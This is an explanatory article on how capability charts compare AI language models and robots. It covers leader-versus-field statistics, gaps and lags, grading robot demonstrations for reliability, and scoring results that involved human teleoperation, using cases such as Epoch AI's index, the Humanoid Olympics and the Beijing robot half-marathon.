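# Ranking AI systems on capability charts: the best performer against the rest

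## What capability charts compare, and who counts as leader or laggard

A capability chart is a table or graph that compares what several AI systems can do, at one date or over time. Research institutes, companies and market analysts publish such charts for language models (the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants) and for robots. Most use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which testers give to each system so they can compare the results. The chart's maker must also decide how much weight to give the best system relative to the others, and that decision can change what a reader concludes even when nobody disputes the scores.

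### A chart of language models and a chart of robots

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, keeps a simple graph of language models, with release date on the horizontal axis and score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on the vertical axis. The ECI is a single number per model that Epoch estimates from results on many benchmarks. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.

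Epoch's chart plots about 200 models. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, and a small model from April 2023 had the lowest, 54.3. Epoch marks the models that set a record when they came out and labels the rest, which are most of the models, "other release". Twelve models came out in July 2026, with scores from 145.2 to 161.6, and none set a record.

Robot charts are more often tables. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robot Comparison Tracker (2026)* (2026) lists nine humanoid robots in columns and 33 questions in rows, from whether the robot can walk autonomously to whether it can beat humans on cost. Each answer is "Yes", "Kind of", "Not Really", "No" or "We don't know". Digit, a warehouse robot from Agility, has 21 "Yes" answers. Fourier's GR-3 has one "Yes" and eleven "We don't know" answers, so its low count may reflect missing information as much as missing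 ability. New Market Pitch sells market research and did not test the robots itself, so the table is more useful as an example of a capability chart than as evidence about the robots.

Other capability charts rely on descriptions of the systems, without physical tests. *An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* (2025) compares four robots on five household steps, such as loading a dishwasher, and ticks a cell if the robot's listed abilities cover what the step needs. One robot, TIAGo, passes all five. Another, Stretch, can grasp, open and close things but passes none, because its description doesn't include the ability to hold them.

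*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten control policies (the software that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements) on physical robots. Each policy attempted each of 18 tasks ten times. The best policy, π0.5, averaged 22.9 points out of 100, and the last, DM0, scored zero.

### The leader, the field and the distance between them

The leader is the system with the best score on a measure at a given date. A laggard is a system well behind the leader on the same measure at the same date, though there is no agreed threshold for "well behind". A system can be a laggard on one measure and much closer to the leader on another. The policy DM0 scored zero on RoboDojo's real tasks. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) gives results from a different test, with 30 tasks across four types of robot, where DM0 had a success rate of 37%, eight points behind the leader.

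The field is all the systems that a chart counts, including the leader. Two charts can have different leaders only because their fields differ. Chen and colleagues also tested 30 policies in simulation, where one called Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA came first and π0.5 third. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA was not among the ten policies in the real-world test, and π0.5 leads in both settings among the ten that were tested in both. The order behind it does change, with InternVLA-A1 second on the real arms and eighth of the ten in simulation.

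Capability charts also leave out some models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* charts the length of tasks that leading language models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and the chart's May 2026 version lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a measurement. The ECI excludes any model with fewer than four benchmark results. Developers also sometimes keep their best models private. The leader on a chart is therefore the best of the systems measured, and a better one may exist.

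A chart that runs over time can include a record line, which shows the best score any system has reached up to each date. On Epoch AI's graph, Claude Fable 5 set the record in June 2026. The strongest models of July, Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1), scored just below it, so the line stayed flat. Epoch draws separate record lines for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for models that don't. A system can therefore hold a record in its group while trailing the overall leader. GPT-4.5 set a record among non-reasoning models in February 2025 with 137.6, about five points below the 142.7 that the reasoning model o1 had reached two months earlier.

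The gap between two systems is the difference in their scores on one date, and the lag is how long one takes to reach a score after the leader has reached it. On a graph with time along the bottom, the gap is a vertical distance and the lag a horizontal one. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a forum post, uses such a graph, with one line for the best score to date among closed models and another for the best among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the gap between these two groups averaged 8 ECI points and the lag averaged four months, or six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed one.

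yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the lag as a formula:

lag = D − T

The lag is the time from T, the earliest date on which any closed model had matched or beaten the trailing model's score, to D, the trailing model's release date. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used. GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, so the lag is 3.4 months. The best closed model already scored 60, and the lag does not measure how long open models will take to reach that score.

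In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that lags are hard to measure because models come out weeks or months apart and rarely tie on score. The laggard has to be compared with the nearest frontier model above or below it, or smooth lines have to be fitted through both series and compared. The lag also varies by skill. According to the 2026 pages listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trail by four months overall, about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

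### Five invented systems

The measures can disagree, and a small made-up example shows this more clearly than real data, which is noisy. Suppose a chart scores five systems in two successive years.

| Place | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (leader) | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Second | 52 | 55 | +3 |
| Third (median) | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Fourth | 41 | 50 | +9 |
| Fifth (last) | 30 | 48 | +18 |
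| Mean of all five | 46.6 | 56.0 | +9.4 |
| Gap, leader to median | 10 | 23 | +13 |
| Gap, leader to last | 30 | 27 | −3 |

Over the year, the leader's score rose by 15 points, while the median, the score of the middle system, rose by only 2. The mean rose by 9.4 points because it includes the large gains at the top and bottom of the table, which don't affect the median.

Whether the leader's advantage grew also depends on which system it is compared with. Its advantage over the median more than doubled, from 10 points to 23, but its advantage over the last system shrank from 30 to 27. This happened because the four followers bunched together while the leader moved away from them. The gap between the second and fifth systems fell from 22 points in year one to 7 in year two. By year two, none of the four had reached the leader's year-one score of 60, so each is at least a year behind. We can't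 work out the exact lag from two readings taken a year apart.

Each row shows a place in the ranking, not a particular system. The system that scored 75 in year two might be the one that scored 30 the year before, and the table would be the same. Someone who had bought one of the five systems would need a table that follows each system by name.

### Three questions that readers bring to a chart

Some readers want to know when any system will first do a particular task, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a bank's software without help. The record line, which rose from 60 to 75, is the relevant one for them because one system's success is enough.

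A hospital that expects to buy an ordinary robot at an ordinary price needs to know what a typical system can do, so it has little use for the best performer's result and should look at the middle of the field. Either the median or the mean could represent the typical system, but in the invented case one grew almost five times as much as the other.

Some readers want to know how far apart the systems are, such as a government watching a rival or a company deciding whether it can still catch up. They need to measure a gap in capability or a lag in time, and to specify whose systems they are comparing.

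A chart maker must choose the question before the statistic. The ten invented scores support both the headline "leader pulls away" and the headline "stragglers close in", and both are arithmetically correct, so someone who picks the statistic after seeing the numbers can find one to suit either headline.

The question also determines which systems the chart must include. METR measures frontier models, so its chart can help estimate when some system will first manage a task of a given length, but it can't show what a typical model does. Epoch AI's survey of robots has the same limitation. For each task, such as folding laundry or delivering food, its researchers took "whichever robot performs best" and graded it on a five-step scale from early research to production deployment. That is a sensible way to find out what robotics has achieved so far, but it reveals little about the average robot.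 The ECI graph includes about 200 models, a wide enough range for all three questions.

### What counts as one system

The maker of a chart first has to decide whether each entry is a model, a product, a company or a country. In Epoch AI's scores for models released up to the end of July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranks ninth, behind eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot ranks third, ahead of Google, if the chart includes only each company's best model, and China ranks second if it includes only each country's best.

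The choice also affects how often the lead changes. By country it hasn't changed at all: according to Epoch AI, every model at the ECI frontier since 2023 came from the United States. By company, the record has changed hands five times since OpenAI's o1-mini took it in September 2024, going back and forth between OpenAI and Google DeepMind until Anthropic took it in June 2026. (Even the country takes a ruling, since Epoch's data list Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom.)

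The size of a lag also depends on how models are grouped. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. Its figure for Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 is seven months, with a range from four to fourteen. Part of the difference may come from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another, but the groups also differ. Meta's Llama models are open-weight and American, so they belong to the lagging group in the first comparison and the leading group in the second.

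One product name can cover several models. On the ECI graph, GPT-5.5 Instant scores 143.6, the plain version of GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7. A chart with a single entry for "GPT-5.5" could be off by 18 points for some users.

Robot rankings differ in whether the system being ranked can include a person. *Humanoid Capabilities Navigator* (Jordan, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) rates humanoids from 0 to 4. It defines the "humanoid robotic system" it rates broadly enough to include outside sensors, conveyors and even remote control by a human. Chen and colleagues rank only the control policy. They also had human experts work the same arms by remote control, and the experts got full marks on all 18 real tasks, but the ranking leaves them out. π0.5 leads the policies with 22.9 points, but a human operator would lead with 100 if the ranking covered the arms together with whoever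 or whatever controls them.

At the other extreme, a chart maker can treat all robots as one entry and build a composite frontier by taking the best result any machine achieved on each task or part of a task. In New Market Pitch's ratings, combining the best cell from every row would describe a robot that doesn't exist, with 25 Yes cells, four more than Digit. Epoch AI ran into the same difficulty with kitchen cleaning. Figure's humanoid had loaded a dishwasher, and another company's arms had wiped counters and scrubbed a greasy pan, but no single machine had cleaned the whole room.

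## Grading demonstrations before they go on the chart

Chart makers get much of their evidence of what robots can do from demonstrations. A demonstration is a performance that a system's maker shows to the public, usually without saying how many attempts failed. It proves that the robot did the task at least once, with those objects and in that setting, but only if nobody was steering it remotely (teleoperation). People apparently steered the Tesla robots that served drinks at an event in 2024.

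### What a video leaves out

The maker chooses which take to publish, so viewers rarely learn how many takes failed. They may not learn the robot's true speed either. In its 2026 survey of robots, Epoch AI found that companies often speed up videos of bedroom tidying, by as much as ten times. SkildAI's video of a robot putting earphones into their case changes speed as it plays, so Epoch AI could only estimate that the robot was at least three times slower than a person.

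People may also reset the scene between attempts, such as by putting a dropped key back on the table. A robot at work would have to deal with the dropped key on its own. Epoch AI suspects that many demonstrations depend on heavy resetting and a narrow choice of objects.

What a robot was trained on matters too, because a robot that can open one lock can't necessarily open others. In a demonstration by the company Physical Intelligence, a robot unlocking a door turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole. Epoch AI took this as a sign that the company had trained the robot on that particular lock.

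New surroundings can cause failures even when the objects stay the same. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) describes older demonstrations so fragile that a change in lighting could ruin them. The head of the robotics company Generalist told the newsletter that his company has basically solved the problem of new backgrounds. He thought other changes were still difficult, such as giving a backpack with buckles to a robot that has trained only on zips.

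A short video can't show endurance. An analyst cited by Understanding AI says the Unitree G1, a common humanoid, works for five to 15 minutes before it needs ten minutes to cool down. A fault in some of Agility Robotics' robots took much longer to appear. After thousands of steps, a flexing circuit board in their legs began to disconnect a cable whenever they crouched, and they fell over.

### How a weak robot can look reliable

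Suppose a robot succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and no attempt affects the next. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that every attempt fails. For a robot that succeeds 10% of the time, the chance of 20 failures in a row is about 12%, so it has an 88% chance of at least one good take in a session of 20.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 take | 5 takes | 20 takes | 100 takes |
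|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Someone who sees only the best take can't tell these three robots apart. The actual chances of getting a successful take may be higher than those in the table, because the crew can move a lamp or adjust the starting position after each failure.

A long run without failures is better evidence, but it only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If a robot fails with probability f on each attempt, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)^n. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is the value of f that makes this chance 5%. That value is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

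If a system succeeds in all 20 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 15%, which is three divided by the number of attempts, at 95% confidence. By the same rule, a company would need 300 successes in a row to support a claim of 99% reliability, and 3,000 to support 99.9%. The rule doesn't work for very small numbers of attempts, but the exact formula shows that a robot that succeeds on its only attempt could still have a failure rate of 95%.

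This grading works only if someone counts every attempt, and a few companies do. DYNA Robotics reported that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human help and a 99.4% success rate, which means about five failures. Allowing for chance, the true failure rate in that set-up was probably below 1.5%. That is strong evidence about folding napkins, but not about folding shirts, which is harder.

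Robots also fail long tasks more often than they fail any single step. If a job has ten steps and the robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). To finish the whole job 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. This assumes that one mistake ruins the job, so a robot that can pick up a dropped plate and carry on will do better. Still, the way errors add up helps explain why the most impressive demonstrations involve tasks that take a person a few minutes at most, while many physical jobs take hours.

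### Epoch AI's five grades

Epoch AI's survey of 14 robot tasks is a good example of how to grade demonstrations. The survey judges each task by the robot that does it best, but excludes robots that follow a script or a remote operator, which rules out most industrial robots now in use. It bases each grade on reliability, speed, cost and how well the skill carries over to new objects and places.

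| Grade | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have managed only fragments of the task | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown separate skills under severe constraints | Connecting PC cables, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the necessary skills work fairly reliably in a controlled setting | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
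| Pilot deployment | Robots do the job in the real world, in a few places or a narrow role | Transporting a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the job commercially, with proven value and adequate safety and quality | Picking varied items in a warehouse, underwater inspection |

The main evidence for package sorting is an uncut, hour-long video from the company Figure. Its humanoid robot moves packages between conveyor belts, handling cardboard boxes quickly and plastic packages more gently, and spreads out the plastic so that a scanner can read the barcode. It was correct about 95% of the time but took roughly four times as long as an average worker. Figure didn't show it handling other types or sizes of package, and Epoch AI knew of no real-world deployment, so the task stayed at "validated in lab".

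For furniture, Epoch AI wanted a robot that can build something like an IKEA dressing table without having trained on that particular model. The closest attempt was a Berkeley robot that holds planks in place. It handles only one type of plank, the last plank has special handles for it to grip, and a person does all the screwing. A short clip of this could easily pass for furniture assembly, even though the robot doesn't do most of the job.

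Warehouse picking has the top grade because robots already do it in working warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person when it can't handle an item. Stretch, from Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy boxes from containers, although an employee has to bring the robot to the right place first.

The reliability figure is the weak point. Epoch AI puts it above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%, based on interviews with roboticists, which are weaker evidence than a count of attempts. For some other tasks, its researchers inferred high reliability because customers keep using the robots. That's plausible, but customers may also put up with failures if a worker is nearby to fix them.

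The grades also depend on how the researchers worded each task. There are more demonstrations of cooking than of furniture assembly, but cooking gets the same low grade because Epoch AI's version requires the robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten examples. DYNA's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. That might have counted as a pilot deployment if the task had been "fold towels", but the actual task includes trousers and sweaters, so its grade is only "validated in lab".

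One inconsistency is harder to defend. Epoch AI marked kitchen cleaning down partly because no single robot had done the whole job, but it graded transporting a person through a building as a pilot deployment, even though no single robot had shown every skill for that task either.

### The Humanoid Olympics

Chart makers can seldom compare a set of videos with the success rate behind them, but a challenge from the roboticist Benjie Holson gave them a good chance to do so. In September 2025, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* set 15 tasks in five events: doors, laundry, tool use, fingertip work and wet cleaning. Each event had a bronze, a silver and a gold task. Entrants had to send an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working on its own. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had, and it needed to succeed only once.

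Physical Intelligence published its attempt three and a half months later in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). Its latest model already had broad training on robot data, and the company fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on examples of each task. Most tasks took less than nine hours of examples. For turning a sock inside out, the company used 176 successful examples, according to Understanding AI. People produced the examples by repeatedly steering a robot through the task.

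The robots completed ten of the tasks, including making a peanut butter sandwich, washing a greasy pan and going through a self-closing door. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* gives the total as 11. The extra task is probably peeling an orange, which the robot did with a tool although Holson had ruled tools out. Physical Intelligence doesn't count it as a success.

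On average, the robots succeeded 52% of the time and scored 72% on a measure that gives credit for partial progress. They took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. At a 52% success rate, the chance of at least one success in three takes is 89%. The videos would therefore look much the same if the robots succeeded 95% of the time, and we know the actual rate only because the company published it.

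Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned a standard vision-language model, which had learned from images and text but not from robot data. It completed none of the tasks and made 9% progress on average. This comparison is better evidence for the value of robot training than any of the videos.

Small changes to the set-up can make a task easier. Holson wanted the robot to take a set of keys dropped into its hand and use the right one without putting them down. Physical Intelligence's robot picked its key up from a table. In a January 2026 follow-up post, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson listed the original version as still unclaimed. No robot had hung up the dress shirt or peeled the orange by hand either.

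Some commenters had also suspected that the robots were waving the sponge around without cleaning much, so Holson's follow-up asks robots to wipe up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue, which is easier to judge. Other new tasks include catching an egg and putting a cover on a duvet. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of the new tasks, even though Holson had relaxed one rule to allow sped-up video.

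### Sprinting is a poor guide to housework

Robots have improved much faster at running. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in 2025, a robot called Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 21.50 seconds (Yang, *Multiple machines beat human records at second World Humanoid Robot Games*, 2026). At the 2026 Games, the same model ran 9.39 seconds, then 8.86, and won the final in 8.64 (Associated Press, *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly*, 2026). Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58. The winning time over 1,500 metres also fell, from over six and a half minutes to 2 minutes 21.64 seconds (Beijing government, *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude*).

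The race timed the robots only up to the finish line. Several of them, including the champion, ran into a padded barrier just beyond it. Some gave off sparks, staff arrived with fire extinguishers, and almost all the robots left on stretchers. The race didn't measure whether a robot could stop, which it needs to be able to do if it has to work near people.

It's also unclear how much the robots did on their own. Humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra runs 100 meters in 8.86 seconds in Beijing* points out that Reuters didn't specify the level of autonomy or the timing method. SBS, citing Huawei, reported that more than 40% of the events required full autonomy, which implies that the rest didn't.

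Running is easier for a robot to master than housework because the surroundings barely react. As one robotics executive told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything." A pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water all behave differently when picked up, and the robot has to predict how. The robotics professor Jonathan Roberts finds the 25 non-sporting events at the Games more interesting than the sprints and jumps because they require real-world skills. These events include bricklaying, sorting books and picking up beans with tweezers.

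It's better to give sprinting and household tasks separate rows on the chart, because a single row for "physical ability" would have to average a superhuman sprint with a 52% success rate at household tasks. After a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record, Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT, warned in Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive* that when a robot does one thing well, people assume a general competence it doesn't have.

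### Two simulated tests with very different scores

A benchmark counts every attempt, which removes the problem of selected takes, but the choice of benchmark can matter as much as the choice of take. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, gives results for two robot benchmarks. On RLBench, the best method succeeded 89.4% of the time, up from about 48% in 2022. On BEHAVIOR-1K, the best team completed 12.4% of tasks, or about 26% with credit for partial progress.

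RLBench and BEHAVIOR-1K are both simulations, so their results don't compare a laboratory with a real home. Stanford HAI's highlights suggest otherwise by describing the 12% as success on "real household tasks". RLBench has 18 short tasks, such as stacking objects, with 100 demonstrations of each to train on. BEHAVIOR-1K has 1,000 activities that people said they wanted help with, and the robot has to move around a simulated home and complete a long series of actions.

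Length alone could explain a gap this large. If each task had an 89.4% chance of success, a run of nineteen would succeed only 12% of the time. This is just an illustration, since different methods lead the two benchmarks. Neither score comes from a physical robot, so a chart should keep both separate from results like DYNA's.

Reports on real deployments can leave out important numbers too. Stanford HAI reports that a Figure robot spent 11 months at a BMW plant and loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of operation, or about 72 parts an hour. This is much better evidence than a video of a robot loading one part. But a chart maker can't calculate a success rate from it without knowing how many parts the robot dropped and how often a worker stepped in.

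### Should demonstrations count at all?

Demonstrations are the earliest sign of a new ability, which is a reason for chart makers not to ignore them, even though waiting for measured results would be more cautious. One real success shows that a task is possible, and a reader who wants to know when any machine will first do the task is looking for that success.

A chart that counted only commercial deployments would have left out the evidence that changed Holson's mind about home robots. He had expected it to be a year or a year and a half before robots could do the hardest of his original tasks. He had also thought that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. He told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six.

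A first video gives little idea of when a useful product will follow. Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology go from a laboratory demonstration to deployed robots in less than ten years. Holson, despite his surprise, thinks Physical Intelligence's skills might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. He estimates that each step towards wider use takes about ten times as much data. That may be changing. Generalist and Skild AI have both announced models that can do a new task after a single demonstration, but these are the companies' own claims.

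Companies also have a financial reason to publish videos that viewers will overrate. Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of Agility Robotics, said in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do whatever a human dancer can. He said many start-ups take advantage of this to raise money. (Agility competes with some of them for customers.)

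The chart should show when each demonstration happened, without scoring it. A genuine video is good evidence that a robot had done something by a certain date, but poor evidence for ranking two robots. A company whose robot works 10% of the time can, by filming repeated attempts for an afternoon, make the same clip as a company whose robot works 99% of the time. The Olympics videos are better evidence than most because an outsider chose the tasks and the company published its success rate.

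### A grading checklist

These steps grade a demonstration for a chart using Epoch AI's five grades. They are stricter than Epoch AI's own practice. Epoch AI rated bedroom tidying as "validated in lab" even though the best robot often fails on its first try.

1. Before watching the video, write down the task, including the objects, the setting, the time limit and what a finished job looks like.
2. Find out who controlled the robot. If a person steered it, or the maker doesn't say, don't list the result as autonomous.
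3. Check for cuts and changes of speed. Record the robot's time as a multiple of a person's.
4. Look for the number of attempts and the number of successes. If either is missing, enter "done at least once" with the date, and go no higher than "significant limits in lab".
5. If the robot never failed, divide 3 by the number of attempts to get the highest plausible failure rate. For fewer than about ten attempts, use the exact formula.
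6. Keep partial-progress scores in a separate column from full successes.
7. Count every time a person stepped in, including to reset the scene.
8. Ask whether the robot trained on the same objects and in the same room. If the maker doesn't say, assume that it did.
9. Record the longest continuous run, including any breaks for cooling or charging.
10. Note who counted the results: the maker, a customer or an independent tester.
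11. Give "validated in lab" only for a counted success rate that would be good enough to try in real work. Give "pilot deployment" only if the robot does the job for real users, and "production deployment" only if it does so commercially and someone has published its failure rate.

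## Scoring results obtained with human help

A robot loading a dishwasher may be working alone, or a person in another room may be controlling its arms. Many results fall between the two, such as when a robot works alone for most of an hour and then needs a person for a minute. A chart maker needs a rule for scoring these results, and the choice of rule can change which system ranks first.

### Four levels of help

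In full teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements throughout, often with hand controllers and a headset showing the view from the robot's cameras. With occasional takeover, the robot works on its own until it gets stuck, and a person then steers it past the problem. In remote assistance, which robotaxi companies use, a person only gives advice or makes a decision, such as which of two boxes to pick up, and the robot controls its own movements. In unaided operation, nobody steers or advises the robot during the task.

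| Level of help | Who moves the robot | Who deals with the hard moments | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full teleoperation | A person | A person | The body can do the task |
| Occasional takeover | Mostly the software | A person | The software can do the easier parts |
| Remote assistance | The software | A person decides, the software acts | The software can do the task once it has the right instruction |
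| Unaided operation | The software | The software | The body and software together can do the task |

A robot can be at two levels at once. For example, it may balance and walk using its own software while a person controls its hands. A chart should then give walking and handling separate rows.

People can also help without controlling anything, by changing a battery or lifting a robot that has fallen over. None of the four levels covers this kind of help. A chart maker should record it separately, since a robot that navigates perfectly but can't get up still needs someone nearby.

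### What a teleoperated success shows

If a person can steer a robot through a task, the robot's motors are strong enough, its arms reach far enough and its grippers can hold the objects. In the RoboDojo test, human operators got full marks with the same arms that the best software used poorly, so the software must account for the missing points, and better arms wouldn't be the obvious way to recover them.

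A robot's success under a human operator is almost no evidence that its software can do the task alone. The operator recognises the objects, plans the order of the steps and notices when a glass begins to slip, which are the hardest parts of most household jobs. In Physical Intelligence's attempt at the Humanoid Olympics, people could steer the robots through the tasks, but the software that learned from them succeeded only about half the time.

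Failures under teleoperation are harder to interpret. The operator may be new to the controls, see the scene from a bad angle or be unable to feel what the robot touches, and the signal may arrive late. A more practised operator might succeed with the same robot. The speed of a teleoperated robot also isn't an upper limit on how fast its body can work, because software doesn't have to wait for a video signal to reach a person and a command to come back.

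The operator's location also matters. If the operator stands next to the robot and watches its hands directly, a success doesn't show that the robot's cameras provide enough information. A success is better evidence about the whole body, including its sensors, when the operator is in another building and has only the camera images.

The date of a teleoperated success is a poor predictor of the date of an autonomous one, because a person could have steered a robot through many of these tasks years before any software could do them. It is still reasonable to treat teleoperated successes as early signs of autonomous ability, since they prove that the hardware isn't the obstacle, and recordings of them can become training data.

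### Tesla's Optimus and 1X's NEO

Tesla showed its humanoid robot, Optimus, at an event near Los Angeles on 10 October 2024. Several robots walked among the guests, served drinks and chatted. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said on stage that the robots would mix with the crowd, but didn't explain how much people were controlling them. Some guests realised that people were involved, and one filmed a robot bartender saying that a human was assisting it.

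Bloomberg reported on 14 October, citing people familiar with the matter, that Tesla staff had remotely overseen many of the Optimus robots' interactions with guests. It also reported that the robots could walk without outside control. A fair chart entry would therefore credit Optimus with walking on its own and list serving drinks and conversation as teleoperated. Someone who filled in the chart on the night of the event and assumed the robots were autonomous because nobody had said otherwise would have had to correct it four days later.

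The company 1X was more open about human help when it began taking orders for its home robot, NEO, on 28 October 2025. NEO cost $20,000, or $499 a month, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. 1X said at the launch that if NEO didn't know how to do a chore, the owner could schedule a session in which a 1X employee would guide the robot remotely, so buyers could find out about the help before they paid.

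On the same day, the Wall Street Journal published Joanna Stern's *I Tried the Robot That's Coming to Live With You. It's Still Part Human* (2025). An operator with a headset controlled NEO during the chores Stern watched. NEO took about five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher. This is evidence that NEO's body can load a dishwasher, though slowly with that operator and those controls. It doesn't measure how often NEO's own software would succeed.

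Tesla's event and 1X's launch produced similar evidence about what their robots could do under human control, but 1X's was much easier to grade because the company disclosed the human help. A chart maker could also treat NEO as a service that includes the operator. That would suit a customer who only wants clean dishes and doesn't mind the operator seeing their kitchen, but it would rank 1X's staff along with its robot.

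### Two kinds of control in one race

The organisers of the humanoid half-marathon in Beijing's E-Town district on 19 April 2026 ranked remote-controlled and autonomous robots together. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), the robots set off 30 seconds apart, and chips and pressure-sensitive mats recorded their progress. A judge followed each robot in a golf cart and noted rule violations, battery swaps and time penalties. The organisers multiplied the time of each remote-controlled robot by 1.2, so a 60-minute run counted as 72 minutes.

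The fastest robot was remote-controlled and took 48 minutes 19 seconds. The fastest autonomous robot took 50 minutes 26 seconds. The scoring multiplied the remote-controlled robot's time by 1.2, to 57:59, so it didn't get the prize despite finishing first (Jones, 2026, *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon*). Both robots came from Honor, a Chinese smartphone maker.

In this race, "autonomous" meant only that the robot found its own way along the course. Li (2026) reported that the rules let people intervene with these robots in four defined situations. Photographs in Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) show engineers changing the batteries of several of them.

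The winner may have had more direct help too. ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026) reports that it hit a barricade in the final sprint, fell, and carried on after staff adjusted it. But ABC Color's *Robots humanoides rebajan casi dos horas tiempo del año pasado* (2026) reports that it was the remote-controlled robot that fell, about 100 metres from the line. The disagreement may come from the robots' names, since Honor entered several copies of one model, called Shandian in Chinese and Lightning or Flash in English reports.

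If ECNS is right, people rescued the robot during its "autonomous" record run of 50:26. The run would still be a good result for navigation over 21 kilometres, but it wouldn't show that the robot could have finished alone. The judges' notes could show whether people intervened, and a results table with a column for interventions would have been more informative than the times alone.

Some robots also depended on external positioning services. Qianxun's *From Remote Control to Full Autonomy* claims that more than two-thirds of the autonomous teams used its positioning technology. Qianxun sells that technology, so it has a reason to stress its part in the race. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) describes robots that combined satellite positioning with cameras, laser sensors and motion sensors. Satellite positioning is not human help, but a robot that relies on it outdoors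 may navigate less well inside a house.

### How the penalty decides the order

It's easy to work out how large the penalty had to be to change the winner. The remote-controlled robot took 2,899 seconds and the autonomous one 3,026 seconds. They tie when the penalty factor is:

3,026 ÷ 2,899 ≈ 1.044

The remote-controlled robot wins only if the factor is below the break-even point. The factor of 1.2 was far above that point, so small changes to it wouldn't have affected first place, but a factor of 1.04 would have made the remote-controlled robot the winner.

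The next two autonomous robots took about 51 and 53 minutes, according to the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). Applying the same calculation to their times shows how far the remote-controlled robot falls in the ranking as the penalty rises.

| Penalty factor | Adjusted time of the remote-controlled robot | Its place |
|---|---|---|
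| 1.00 | 48:19 | First |
| 1.04 | 50:15 | First |
| 1.05 | 50:44 | Second |
| 1.08 | 52:11 | Third |
| 1.10 | 53:09 | Fourth or lower |
| 1.20 | 57:59 | Fourth or lower |

A robot that was over two minutes faster than every rival can therefore place outside the top three because of a 10% penalty. Its performance is the same in the top and bottom rows.

Liang Liang of the Chinese Institute of Electronics told Xinhua that the organisers chose the factor to encourage research on autonomous navigation, which humanoids will need in daily life. That is a sensible aim for a competition, but a capability chart that copied the adjusted times would include the effect of this incentive as well as the robots' measured performance.

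The adjusted time can also be misleading outside the race. The remote-controlled robot ran the half-marathon about nine minutes faster than the human record of 57:20, but its adjusted official time of 57:59 makes it look slower than the record holder.

The race gives a rough estimate of how much remote control helps. Honor's best remote-controlled robot was about 4% faster than its best autonomous one, which was the same model and ran the same course. That suggests a factor nearer 1.04 than 1.2. But this is only one pair of runs, and a fall by either robot near the finish could account for part of the difference.

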